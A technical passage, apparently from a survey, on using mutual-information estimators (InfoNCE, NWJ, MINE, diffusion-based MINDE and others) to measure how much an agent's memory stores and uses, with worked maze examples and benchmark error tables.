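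This limit can be exceeded, since the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about $1 - 6\times10^{-8}$, which corresponds to 7.97 nats. The problem comes from calculating the information through $\rho$ rather than from storing the data in 32 bits. At 6.56 nats, $Y$ differs from its best prediction given $X$ by about 0.0014 on average, which 32-bit numbers represent easily, so a program that measured this difference directly would avoid the problem. Spreading the information over many dimensions also avoids it, because each pair of coordinates has only a moderate correlation.

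The second difficulty is that the pointwise mutual information can vary widely between pairs. Foresti and colleagues construct variables for which it takes one value with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$:

$$-\ln p \quad\text{or}\quad \ln k - \ln(1-p),$$

where $k$ is the number of equally likely values in the second case. Suppose an agent sees a code with a million possible values in 1% of its episodes and nothing in the rest, and that it remembers perfectly. Then $p = 0.99$ and $k = 10^6$. An ordinary episode contributes 0.01 nats and an episode with a code contributes 18.4, so the mutual information is 0.194 nats with a standard deviation of 1.83 per episode. Even if the density ratio is known exactly, an average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 0.058 nats, or 30% of the true value.

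About half of all batches of 64 contain no episode with a code, and the average for such a batch is 0.01 nats. A critic also has few of the rare episodes to train on, so in practice the variance can turn into bias. Foresti and colleagues saw this in their tests of such variables.

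## Writing the memory question as a quantity a bound can estimate

Every bound needs two variables, and which two depends on what we mean by "how much does the agent remember?" Stored information is $I(M_t;Z_t)$, relevant information is $I(M_t;S_t)$ or $I(M_t;B_t)$, and memory use is $I(A_t;Z_t\mid O_t)$.

In the noise-free T-maze, all three equal 1 bit for a perfect agent at the junction, because only the sign varies in its past. In Bakker's noisy version, each corridor observation contains two random numbers. A recurrent network whose hidden state depends on those numbers can store an infinite amount of information about them, but its memory use and its information about the layout are still 1 bit each.

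### Stored information can be infinite

A uniformly random real number has infinitely many decimal digits, each carrying 3.32 bits. Suppose a hidden unit stores such a number and halves it at every step. After 50 steps the value has shrunk by a factor of about $10^{15}$ and is too small to noticeably affect any action. In exact arithmetic every original digit can still be recovered, so the stored information is infinite.

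This happens in almost any deterministic network. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) restates a theorem for feedforward networks whose inputs have a continuous density. If the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, the information between the input and any hidden layer is infinite for almost all weights. A recurrent network isn't strictly covered because it reuses the same weights at every step. A lemma in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) assumes only that one continuous variable is a continuous function of another on some region. Its proof divides the outputs in that region into $n$ equally likely cells. If the region has probability $\delta$, identifying the cell contributes about $\delta\log n$ to the information, which is therefore infinite because $n$ can be arbitrarily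 large.

A finite dataset makes the problem harder to see but does not solve it. If the past takes $n$ recorded values with equal probability, and the network maps each to a different hidden state, then $I(M_t;Z_t)=\log n$, which is 13.3 bits for 10,000 episodes and 19.9 bits for a million. An untrained network with random weights gives the same value. Rounding the hidden state to 32-bit numbers makes the true mutual information finite, but its upper limit for 32 hidden units is 1,024 bits, and no distribution-free guaranteed lower bound from 10,000 episodes can exceed 33.8 bits.

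This problem affected a well-known debate about how networks learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that the information between a network's input and its hidden layers first rises during training and then falls, as if the network were discarding irrelevant detail. They had divided each neuron's output into 30 bins. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that the network was deterministic and the dataset had 4,096 inputs, so the true value was $\ln 4096 = 8.3$ nats throughout training. With smaller bins, the curves flatten towards 8.3. The binned estimate fell because the hidden states of similar inputs moved closer together and so occupied fewer bins. A falling binned estimate for an agent's memory may therefore mean that its hidden states are clustering.

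Binned estimates can also violate the data processing inequality. If a hidden unit stores the maze cue as ±0.001, coarse bins give an estimate of zero bits. If the next update multiplies the value by 500, the same bins give an estimate of one bit, although no new information has arrived.

### Noise and quantisation

One remedy is to add noise to the memory state. If a hidden unit has a Gaussian value with variance 1 and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the unit holds

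$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)\text{ bits},$$

which is 3.3 bits for $\sigma=0.1$ and 6.6 bits for $\sigma=0.01$. For 32 independent units, the totals are 107 and 213 bits. The answer therefore depends on the noise level, and the agent's behaviour may not help to choose it. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers with noise inside the network. The noise-free network made 50 errors on average on a set of handwritten digits. With $\sigma=0.1$ it made 51, with 0.2 it made 86 and with 0.5 about 2,200. Any noise level up to 0.1 would have served equally well, yet each tenfold change moves the measurement by 3.3 bits per unit.

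The agent has to run with this noise, so in a recurrent network the noise from earlier steps passes through later updates. The distribution of $M_t$ given the past is then no longer a simple Gaussian, which makes estimation harder. Goldfeld and colleagues handled the same problem between layers by passing each input through the network many times and treating the results as a mixture of Gaussians. For a network with hidden layers of at most ten units, their theorem required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of about 0.8 nats. They used 4 million, and adding more did not change the results.

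Some networks already contain suitable noise. Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka et al., 2026) proves that this keeps the information finite for smooth activations such as tanh. Ordinary dropout, which switches units off at random, does not keep it finite, because the surviving units keep their exact values. If the designer turns Gaussian dropout off when the agent is deployed, the information becomes infinite again.

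Adilova and colleagues point out that mutual information can be low because the noise is strong or because the activations are tightly clustered. A unit with spread 1 and noise 1 holds half a bit, and so does one with spread 0.1 and noise 0.1. In about 500 trained models, low mutual information did not reliably go with tight clusters.

The other remedy is quantisation, which restricts the memory state to $K$ codes, so stored information cannot exceed $\log K$. If the network itself rounds its state, the mutual information is finite and can even be calculated exactly, which is the subject of *Information Bottleneck* (2021). Rounding only a copy of the state for measurement can miss information that the network stores. Li and colleagues found 1.06 bits in a quantised copy of a recurrent network's state, although their task, with two remembered cues, requires 2. The network carried the rest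 in its continuous state.

### Relevant information as a fraction of the maximum

The environment state is a better-behaved target because the history sets a natural maximum. Everything in the memory state comes from the history, so the data processing inequality gives

$$I(M_t;S_t)\le I(Z_t,O_t;S_t)=I(B_t;S_t).$$

The equality holds because the belief keeps all the information the history contains about the current state. The maximum equals $H(S_t)$ minus the average entropy of the belief. If the memory state does not yet include the current observation, the belief should exclude it too. Dividing $I(M_t;S_t)$ by the maximum gives the fraction of the available information that the agent retains.

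Suppose the maze sign is wrong 10% of the time. The history then holds only 0.531 bits about the layout. An agent that remembers the sign perfectly also holds 0.531 bits, so it retains 100% of the available information. Dividing by the layout's entropy of 1 bit would give 53%, which counts the sign's errors as memory failures. An agent whose memory matches the sign 90% of the time matches the layout 82% of the time, so it holds 0.320 bits and retains 60%.

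The result is different if the target is the belief. The belief has two possible values, "90% up" and "90% down", so its entropy as a random variable is 1 bit. The imperfect memory holds 0.531 bits about it, or 53%. Both fractions are valid, but they are not interchangeable.

Comparing hidden states with beliefs, as Lambrechts and colleagues do, can also bring back the infinite-information problem. Both are deterministic functions of the history, so the information between them can be infinite when observations are continuous. $I(M_t;S_t)$ stays finite as long as $I(B_t;S_t)$ is finite, and noise in the observations usually ensures this. When the state is continuous, Lambrechts and colleagues represent the belief by a set of states sampled from it, known as particles. A single particle drawn from the exact belief has the same relation to the memory state as the true state does, so it would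 give $I(M_t;S_t)$. Adding particles moves the result towards $I(M_t;B_t)$, so the measurement depends on the number of particles.

An agent can retain a high fraction of the available information and still forget the fact it needs. In the noise-free maze with a 50-step corridor, an optimal agent visits 102 states equally often, so its memory can carry at most 6.67 bits about the state. Of these, 5.67 describe the position and 1 describes the layout. An agent that tracked its position perfectly but forgot which layout the sign indicated would retain 85%. The fraction is more useful if it measures only what the agent remembers about the layout when it reaches the junction.

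Li and colleagues use a similar fraction as a pass mark. A memory passes only if it resolves more than 90% of the required information wherever the task requires any, and they measure surplus only in memories that pass. Without this check, a memory that stored nothing would look compact.

The decoder bound is well suited to estimating relevant information because a simulator's designer often knows the target's entropy. If that entropy is exact, dividing a valid lower bound on the information by it gives a lower bound on the fraction retained.

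### Memory use and its ceiling

Memory use cannot exceed the uncertainty about the action given the current observation:

$$I(A_t;Z_t\mid O_t)\le H(A_t\mid O_t)\le\log(\text{number of actions}).$$

With 18 Atari actions, the limit is 4.17 bits. The agents that Dann and colleagues recorded took 5% of their actions at random, which leaves at least 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each action whatever the past and lowers the limit to 3.70 bits. Both limits are well below the 6-bit ceiling of InfoNCE with a batch of 64. Even if the past determined which of 18 equally likely actions the agent took, the InfoNCE estimate with the best critic would average 3.96 bits, slightly below the true 4.17.

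Memory use has no such limit when actions are continuous. Suppose a gripper's target position depends on a remembered weight and varies across episodes with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the policy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 mm. If the target position is also Gaussian, the memory use is 3.3 bits. Reducing the noise to 0.1 mm raises it to 6.6 bits, although the agent remembers nothing new.

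The actions may also come from expert demonstrations instead of the agent. *Divide-and-Remember* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026), a paper on robot memory, splits $I(A_t;Z_t\mid O_t)$ into a part that the memory keeps, $I(A_t;M_t\mid O_t)$, and a part that it discards, $I(A_t;Z_t\mid O_t,M_t)$. For an agent's own actions the discarded part is zero, because the past can influence the action only through the memory state and the current observation. For an expert's actions it can be large, and the total then measures how much of the past the task requires, not how much the agent uses.

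### The error in a difference of losses

The usual way to estimate memory use is to train two action predictors. One, $q_0(a\mid o)$, sees only the current observation. The other, $q_1(a\mid o,z)$, also sees the past. Their average log losses on new episodes are

$$L_0=H(A_t\mid O_t)+D_0,\qquad L_1=H(A_t\mid O_t,Z_t)+D_1,$$

where $D_0$ and $D_1$ are the average Kullback–Leibler divergences of the true action probabilities from each predictor. Subtracting gives

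$$L_0-L_1=I(A_t;Z_t\mid O_t)+D_0-D_1.$$

This estimate is the conditional version of the difference of entropies. Like the unconditional version, it is not a bound, because a poor memoryless predictor raises it and a poor predictor with access to the past lowers it.

The table gives the effect at the maze junction, where the two signs are equally likely. The first four rows describe an agent that follows the sign 90% of the time, and the last describes one that ignores it and flips a coin.

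| Memoryless predictor: probability of "up" | Predictor with the past: probability of the sign's direction | $L_0$ (bits) | $L_1$ (bits) | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 99% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.32 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 90% | 3.33 | 0.47 | 2.86 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 50% | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0 |

In the last row, an agent without memory appears to use a third of a bit. The estimate of 2.86 bits is impossible, since a choice between two actions carries at most one bit, but with 18 actions it would look plausible. A researcher can easily create a bad memoryless predictor by accident, for example by blanking the memory input of a policy trained with memory. The policy may still choose one direction confidently, because it never had to learn to spread probability across both actions when memory was missing.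 It is safer to train a separate memoryless predictor on the same data, with the same capacity and as much tuning as the predictor with memory.

If $H(A_t\mid O_t)$ is known from another source, $H(A_t\mid O_t)-L_1$ is an ordinary decoder bound. At the junction, where the observation is always the same, we can get this entropy by counting the turns. Yu and colleagues train their memory on this bound and can ignore the entropy because the data fix it, but measuring the information in bits requires its value. They also note that their robot policy trains with a flow-matching loss, a way of teaching a network to turn noise into actions, which does not bound the likelihood of an action. The difference between two such losses therefore can't be read as a number of bits.

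The same error affects measurements of how much information a summary loses. *MemOnce* (2026), a paper on language-model memory, defines this loss as the uncertainty about the target given the current input and the memory, minus the uncertainty given the current input and the full history. The true loss is never negative, but the measured loss can be. Suppose the sign in the maze is correct 90% of the time, and a model predicts the turn with 90% confidence from a summary and 99% confidence from a long transcript containing the same sign. The measured loss is then 0.47 − 0.68 = −0.21 bits.

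### An upper bound from the agent's own probabilities

Many agents compute a probability for each action before sampling one. Those probabilities, $\pi(a\mid o,m)$, are the ideal predictor with access to the past, so $D_1$ is zero. Only the memoryless predictor's error remains, and it can only raise the estimate:

$$I(A_t;Z_t\mid O_t)\le\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid O_t,M_t)\,\|\,q_0(\cdot\mid O_t)\big)\Big].$$

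This is the known-encoder upper bound, with the agent's policy as the encoder. Computing the divergence from the full list of probabilities also removes the noise from sampling actions. In the third row of the table, 0.85 bits becomes a valid upper bound, and further training of $q_0$ can only bring the bound closer to 0.53.

The predictor $q_0$ does not need training. Poole and colleagues average the encoder density over the other items in a batch, and here one can average $\pi(a\mid o,m_j)$ over the memory states of other episodes. Those memory states can come from any episodes, because the upper bound holds for every $q_0$, but the corresponding lower bound requires memory states that occurred with the same observation. This approach reveals less about an agent that chooses its actions deterministically. If the actions are also continuous, the upper bound is infinite for any smooth $q_0$.

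### Shuffling within the same observation

Critic bounds also work when the agent's probabilities are unavailable. To measure memory use, the critic must compare true pairs of action and past with shuffled pairs drawn from $p(a\mid o)\,p(z\mid o)$, in which the two are independent given the observation. Shuffling actions across all episodes, whatever their observations, instead measures $I(A_t;Z_t,O_t)$, which equals memory use plus $I(A_t;O_t)$.

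Suppose an arrow at the junction shows the correct turn and was already visible one step earlier. An agent that follows the arrow in front of it uses no memory. With unrestricted shuffling, the past arrow matches the turn in every true pair but only half the shuffled ones, so a critic gives an estimate of 1 bit. If each shuffled pair combines a past arrow and a turn from episodes with the same current arrow, the two always match, and the estimate is zero.

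Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, prove that InfoNCE built this way is a lower bound on conditional mutual information. In the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\log\frac{e^{f(a_i,z_i,o)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K e^{f(a_i,z_j,o)}}\right]\le I(A_t;Z_t\mid O_t),$$

where all $K$ pairs in a batch share the observation $o$. They used the method to remove speaker identity from speech representations, by taking true and shuffled pairs from the same speaker. The accuracy of a classifier that identified the speaker fell from 93.4% to 71.2%, while the accuracy for speech sounds rose slightly, from 63.6% to 64.3%. Recognising the speaker no longer helped the critic, just as recognising the current observation should not help a critic that measures memory.

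Tsai and colleagues also prove a lower bound that is easier to compute, in which the critic does not receive the shared variable. This bound can miss all the information. In the maze with a second sign that reads "obey" or "reverse", the turn gives no information about the cue without the second sign, so a critic that receives only the turn and the cue detects none of the 1 bit that the agent uses. A critic for measuring memory use should therefore receive $O_t$ as an input.

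Camera images never repeat exactly, so a batch that shares one observation may contain a single episode. *Factorized Contrastive Learning* (2023) notes that sampling from the conditional distribution is hard in such cases and describes a workaround from *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022), which is to weight the other samples by how similar their conditioning variable is to the current sample's. Imperfect matching adds some of $I(A_t;O_t)$ back into the estimate. In the arrow example, if 10% of the shuffled partners come from episodes with the opposite arrow, the critic's target rises from 0 to $\log_2(1/0.9)=0.15$ bits.

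### From a count of memory states to stored bits

The theorem of Dann and colleagues limits memory use by a count of memory states. Replacing the count with stored information gives an inequality that also covers noisy, real-valued memories:

$$I(A_t;Z_t\mid O_t)\le I(M_t;Z_t\mid O_t)=I(M_t;Z_t)-I(M_t;O_t)\le I(M_t;Z_t).$$

The first step applies the data processing inequality separately for each observation, which is valid because the past affects the action only through $M_t$ and $O_t$. The equality holds because the agent forms $M_t$ before $O_t$ arrives, so $M_t$ and $O_t$ are independent given the past. The subtracted term is the information the memory state already held about the observation. For a memory with $K$ states and a fixed update rule, $I(M_t;Z_t)=H(M_t)\le\log K$, and the original theorem follows.

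A valid lower bound on memory use is therefore also a lower bound on stored information. It can be exact, since the two quantities can be equal. If a noisy memory matches the sign 90% of the time and the agent always follows its memory, both are 0.531 bits, while counting the memory's two states gives 1 bit.

The gap is wider when the randomness is in the action. An agent that remembers the sign perfectly but follows it only 90% of the time also uses 0.531 bits, yet it stores 1 bit. Li and colleagues prove that a discrete memory with a fixed update rule needs the full bit to reproduce this behaviour, because the memory must distinguish any two pasts after which the action probabilities differ, even slightly.

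A single action may also reveal only a fraction of what the agent is holding for later. Let $R_k$ be all the observations and actions from step $t$ up to the observation $O_{t+k}$. Then

$$\sum_{k\ge0}I(A_{t+k};Z_t\mid R_k)\le I(M_t;Z_t\mid O_t).$$

To see why, we can track the information that $M_t$ and $Z_t$ share beyond the records since step $t$. Each action reduces this information by exactly the amount it reveals. A new observation cannot increase it, because the environment produces the observation without access to $M_t$ except through the recorded actions. The total revealed therefore cannot exceed the starting amount.

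For the sign that lists ten random turns, each junction contributes 1 bit, so the sum is 10 bits and the memory needs at least 1,024 states. The bound from a single action was only two states. In the robot task with two cues, the sum is 2 bits before the grasp, 1 bit between grasp and placement, and zero afterwards, although the waiting action uses neither cue. If the environment shows a cue again before the agent needs it, the cue becomes part of $R_k$ and drops out of the sum. The same applies to a note the agent wrote earlier and rereads.

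Estimating this sum is harder than estimating a single term. Each term needs its own lower bound, but the agent's action probabilities readily give only an upper bound. Shuffled pairs must also share the whole record $R_k$, and matching records become rarer with every step.

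## Tests on data whose mutual information is known

Theorems about the best critic don't account for errors from training, network size and limited data. To measure the total error, researchers generate data in a way that determines its true mutual information, then compare the estimate with that value.

### Making data with a known answer

The simplest test data are Gaussian. If $X$ and $Y$ each have $d$ components, and each component of $X$ has correlation $\rho$ with its counterpart in $Y$ and none with the others, then

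$$I(X;Y) = -\frac{d}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

With 20 dimensions, a correlation of $\rho = 0.426$ gives 2 nats of mutual information, and $\rho = 0.795$ gives 10. Gaussian data are an easy test because their mutual information depends only on correlations, which a linear method can measure.

Researchers make the test harder by applying an invertible transformation to each variable separately. The mutual information stays the same because, by the data processing inequality, neither the transformation nor its inverse can add information. For example, one can cube every value of $Y$, or use a normalizing flow to bend the points into crescents, circles or an S-shaped surface.

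Such transformations also leave the density ratio of every pair unchanged, so they cannot produce a new kind of dependence. Foresti and colleagues therefore start from several distributions. In one, $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $Y$ is $X$ plus uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon$ below one half, the mutual information is $\varepsilon - \ln 2\varepsilon$, or 2.35 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. In another, they divide two Gaussian vectors by the same random number. The results have positive mutual information even if the original vectors were independent, because an extreme value of one makes an extreme value of the other more likely.

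For real images, one can draw a digit at random and then pick two different pictures of it. The pictures share only the digit, so their mutual information is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats, or 3.32 bits. Replacing the second digit with a random one half the time lowers the mutual information to 0.63 nats. Foresti and colleagues extend the method to continuous quantities by drawing two correlated brightness levels and applying them to two images. These reference values are exact only if the class or brightness can be determined with certainty from each image. If some pictures could show either a cat or a dog, for example, the true value is lower.

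### Bias and variance in the 2019 tests

Poole and colleagues tested the critic bounds on 20-dimensional Gaussian pairs, raising the correlation in steps during training. In a second problem, they mixed the components of $Y$ with a random matrix and cubed the results. With batches of 64, InfoNCE was steady but levelled off at its ceiling of 4.16 nats, while NWJ fluctuated widely. On the cubed data, the interpolated bound with $\alpha = 0.01$ came closest to the true mutual information.

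Song and Ermon ran similar tests, also with batches of 64, and added an estimator that fits normalizing flows to the joint distribution and to each variable alone. The table gives the size of the average error in nats and the variance in squared nats.

| Estimator | Error at 2 nats, Gaussian | Error at 10 nats, Gaussian | Variance at 10 nats, Gaussian | Error at 10 nats, cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
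| InfoNCE | 0.25 | 5.89 | 0.00 | 5.99 |
| NWJ | 0.12 | 2.97 | 99.0 | 4.70 |
| SMILE, $\tau = 5$ | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 2.16 |
| Normalizing flows | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 3.55 |

At 10 nats, the ceiling alone accounts for 5.84 of InfoNCE's error of 5.89. The NWJ estimate has a standard deviation of about 10 nats. For the best critic with 64 shuffled pairs, the theory gives 2,753 nats, but most of that comes from pairs so rare that they probably never appeared in the test. (Song and Ermon also give a mean squared error of 28 for NWJ here. It cannot be smaller than the variance, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

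Cubing hardly affected InfoNCE but raised the error of the flows twentyfold. Cubing squeezes values near zero together, so the density of $Y$ has an infinitely high spike that the flows have to reproduce. A critic only has to model the density ratio, which cubing does not change, although the network still has to learn to undo the cubing.

These tests used new data at every training step, so the critics could not overfit. Poole and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters when critics are trained on a fixed log of an agent's behaviour.

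### Self-consistency tests

Song and Ermon also proposed three tests that need no reference value:

- **Independence.** If the variables are independent, the estimate should be zero.
- **Data processing.** Adding a processed copy of a variable to the data should not change the estimate.
- **Additivity.** Two independent copies of the same problem should give twice the estimate.

They ran the tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). $X$ was an image and $Y$ was its top $t$ rows, with the rest blank. For the data processing test, they added a second copy of the image to $X$ and its top $t-3$ rows to $Y$. For additivity, they used two unrelated images and the top rows of each.

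Most of the estimators returned zero when $Y$ was blank, but a generative estimator, which fitted separate models to the joint distribution and to each variable, did not. On data processing, InfoNCE and SMILE did well, MINE did badly on MNIST, and the generative estimator did badly on CIFAR-10. On additivity, the generative estimator came close to the correct ratio of 2. The critic-based estimators passed only when $Y$ had very few rows, and their ratio fell to 1 as the number of rows grew.

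The log K ceiling explains this failure for InfoNCE. A few rows are enough to tell most images apart, so the true information soon exceeds the ceiling. With a batch of 64, InfoNCE then returns about 4.16 nats whether it is given one image or two. An additivity ratio near 1 therefore suggests that an estimate has saturated.

No estimator passed all three tests. Passing them would not prove accuracy, because an estimator that always returned half the true value would also pass.

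### How diffusion-based estimators work

More recent generative estimators use diffusion models, which train on data with anything from a trace of added noise to almost pure noise. At each noise level, the best possible denoiser reveals the score, which is the direction in which the log density of the noisy data rises fastest. To estimate $I(X;Y)$, one trains a network to denoise $X$ with and without access to $Y$. If $Y$ says nothing about $X$, the two scores agree. If $Y$ is informative, they differ, and the mutual information is the sum of their squared differences over all noise levels:

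$$I(X;Y) \approx \frac12\int \mathbb{E}\,\big\|s(x_t, t, y) - s(x_t, t)\big\|^2\,dt,$$

where $x_t$ is $X$ after noise has acted on it for time $t$, at a constant rate. Suppose $X$ is the maze cue, coded as ±1, and $Y$ is a perfect memory of it. At a moderate noise level, the denoiser without the memory often has to guess a value near zero, while the denoiser with the memory knows whether the answer is +1 or −1. Their disagreement, added up over noise levels, comes to 1 bit.

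The method needs no shuffled pairs, so it has no log K ceiling and no exponentially noisy average. However, it does not give a lower bound. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the true scores are identical, but two trained approximations of them never agree exactly. Their squared differences cannot cancel, so the estimate comes out above zero. The estimate would therefore tend to be positive even for an agent with no memory.

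Foresti and colleagues' MINDE-C estimator works this way. A second version, MINDE-J, denoises $X$ and $Y$ together. MINDE-C models only one of the variables, so the larger one can serve as the condition. To measure how much information a hidden state holds about a cue, one would denoise the cue and give the network the hidden state as the condition.

### Seven estimators compared

Foresti and colleagues' July 2026 benchmark compares two nearest-neighbour estimators, KSG (Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger) and WKL, with three variational ones and the two diffusion-based ones. The table gives some of the errors, in nats. The Gaussian and S-shaped data have few dimensions and 10,000 samples. The last two columns use images of the same class.

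| Estimator | Gaussian, 2 nats | Gaussian, 10 nats | S-shaped surface, 2 nats | Raw MNIST, 2.3 nats | CIFAR-10 embeddings (16 numbers), 2.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.05 | 3.79 | 0.69 | too slow | 0.00 |
| WKL | 0.02 | 3.01 | 0.28 | too slow | 2.30 |
| MINE | 0.02 | 3.88 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 0.03 | 4.59 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 0.02 |
| InfoNCE | 0.03 | 3.89 | 1.13 | too slow | 0.01 |
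| MINDE-C | 0.16 | 2.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| MINDE-J | 1.22 | 1.94 | 0.37 | unstable | 6.50 |

Each of the three classes of estimator has the smallest error in at least one column, and Foresti and colleagues conclude that none is best in every case. At 2 nats on Gaussian data, the nearest-neighbour and variational estimators are almost exact, and MINDE-J has the largest error. At 10 nats, MINDE-J has the smallest error, but it is still off by almost 2 nats.

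The shape of the data strongly affects InfoNCE's accuracy. Its error rises from 0.03 on the Gaussian data to 1.13 on the S-shaped data, even though both have 2 nats of mutual information and an invertible transformation connects them. An agent's hidden states may well lie on a curved surface too, so accuracy on Gaussian data is weak evidence of accuracy on hidden states.

Foresti and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour methods for data with few dimensions, because they need much less computation than the variational estimators and were generally more accurate, especially when mutual information was high. Results on individual distributions were more mixed. At a true value of 5 nats, the nearest-neighbour estimator WKL had an error of 0.08 on a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution, compared with 0.37 for InfoNCE, but on Gaussian data WKL's error was 0.64 and InfoNCE's was 0.30. When rare events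 carried much of the information and the true value was 3 nats, the errors were 1.00 for MINE, 0.42 for WKL and 0.29 for MINDE-C.

### Many dimensions, few samples

To test larger problems, Foresti and colleagues stacked independent components that each carried 2 nats, and used 100,000 samples. On Gaussian data with 64 dimensions, the true mutual information is 128 nats. The estimates were 99.6 nats for MINDE-C, 60.7 for WKL, 9.5 for MINE, 6.24 for InfoNCE and 5.0 for KSG. InfoNCE's estimate is $\ln 512$, the maximum possible with a batch of 512. WKL's estimate is an average over runs, with a standard deviation of about 24 nats. KSG's estimate fell from 8.9 nats with 8 dimensions to 5.0 with 64, although the true value rose eightfold.

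MINDE-C also lost accuracy on other distributions. When Foresti and colleagues converted the Gaussian components to uniform ones, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, MINDE-C returned 50 nats instead of 99.6. The density of a uniform variable drops abruptly at the edges, so its score is hard for a network to learn. MINDE-J returned 288 nats on the skewed distribution, more than twice the true value.

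Diffusion-based estimators also need more data. With 4 dimensions and a truth of 8 nats, the average estimates on Gaussian data were:

| Samples | MINDE-C | MINDE-J | MINE | WKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 360 | 46.8 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 28.9 | 14.3 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| 100,000 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 8.2 |

With 100 samples, MINDE-C's error is far more misleading than MINE's, because a researcher who saw its estimate of 360 nats might conclude that an agent remembers a great deal. MINE is off by a nat or two at every sample size, always in the same direction.

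In the stacked tests, information and dimension rise together, so one cannot tell which of them makes an estimator fail. A recurrent agent with 512 hidden units that stores a single bit has many dimensions but little information. The closest test in the benchmark uses 512-dimensional CIFAR-10 embeddings, in which images share at most 2.3 nats. The variational estimators had errors between 0.00 and 0.05 nats on this test. Both diffusion-based estimators failed because of numerical instability, and the nearest-neighbour methods took too long.

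### Compressing the data first

The embeddings in these tests came from a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, which turned each CIFAR-10 photograph into a short list of numbers. With 16 numbers per image, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE had errors between 0.01 and 0.03 nats whenever the images shared any information. On the raw photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each, the variational estimators failed completely.

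Raw MNIST images are simpler, but estimates from them were still poor. With 50,000 pairs and a true value of 0.5 nats, MINE was off by 0.24 nats and NWJ by 0.41. In the brightness test, where the true value was 5 nats, MINE was off by 2.30, NWJ by 3.49 and MINDE-C by 0.93. InfoNCE exceeded the time limit because it used a joint critic instead of a separable one.

A critic that sees only raw pixels has to learn to recognise objects just from being told whether two pictures belong together. A trained ResNet's features already contain most of what that critic would have to learn. If the ResNet was trained on the same ten classes, as such networks usually are, its features also separate the images by class, which is the only thing the two images share. The tiny errors therefore show that critics work well on well-organised data, but not that an agent's activations are equally well organised.

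A lower bound computed from compressed data is also a lower bound for the original data, just as a lower bound for the cue is also a lower bound for the whole past. But one has to choose the compression without using the evaluation pairs, or it could encode which items are paired.

### Five hundred dimensions and 256 samples

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, study cases with fewer samples than dimensions. They generated ten correlated Gaussian pairs with 4 bits of mutual information in total, then used two fixed random networks to map each side to 500 dimensions. From only 256 samples, their procedure with an InfoNCE critic recovered almost exactly 4 bits.

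This worked because the dependence had only ten dimensions, however many numbers described it. Abdelaleem and colleagues then spread the same 4 bits over more pairs. For Gaussian data, they derived the number of samples below which no dependence is detectable, which is $d(1-\rho)^2/2\rho^2$ for $d$ pairs with correlation $\rho$. The table applies this formula to their three cases.

| Correlated pairs | Correlation of each | Detection threshold (samples) | InfoNCE estimate of the 4 bits |
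|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | about 1 | correct from a few hundred samples |
| 100 | 0.23 | about 550 | only part, even with 100,000 samples |
| 500 | 0.11 | about 18,000 | far too low, even with 100,000 samples |

The threshold is optimistic because it ignores the need to learn what the random networks did, and because detecting a dependence takes less data than measuring it. But it explains why the total number of bits is a poor guide to difficulty. Four bits are easy to find in ten strong correlations, but can't be distinguished from chance correlations when they are spread over 500 weak ones.

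Abdelaleem and colleagues conclude that a reliable estimate requires dependence with few dimensions, a critic flexible enough to represent it, and enough samples to cover those few dimensions. Since nobody knows in advance whether real data meet these conditions, they recommend several checks:

1. Start with InfoNCE. If it comes close to the log K ceiling, use a larger batch or another estimator.
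2. During training, track the estimate on held-out pairs, and keep the critic from the point where that estimate peaks.
3. Lengthen the output vectors of a separable critic until the estimate stops rising.
4. Split the data into two, three and up to ten equal parts, and repeat the estimate on each part.
5. If the estimate changes roughly in a straight line with the number of parts, extrapolate to unlimited data and report an error range. If it curves, report that the estimation failed.

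In check 2, Abdelaleem and colleagues use the held-out pairs to decide when to stop, but report the critic's value on the training pairs because the held-out value was consistently too low in their tests. The training value is not a lower bound, since any memorisation before the held-out value peaked inflates it. It never significantly exceeded the true mutual information in their experiments, but anyone who wants to prove that an agent remembers something should report the held-out value as well.

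When the true mutual information was 8 bits, InfoNCE with a batch size of 128 stayed near its ceiling of 7 bits, and SMILE rose far above the true value as the dataset grew. SMILE stayed close to 8 bits when Abdelaleem and colleagues used a critic that adds noise to its output vectors and is penalized for the information those vectors keep.

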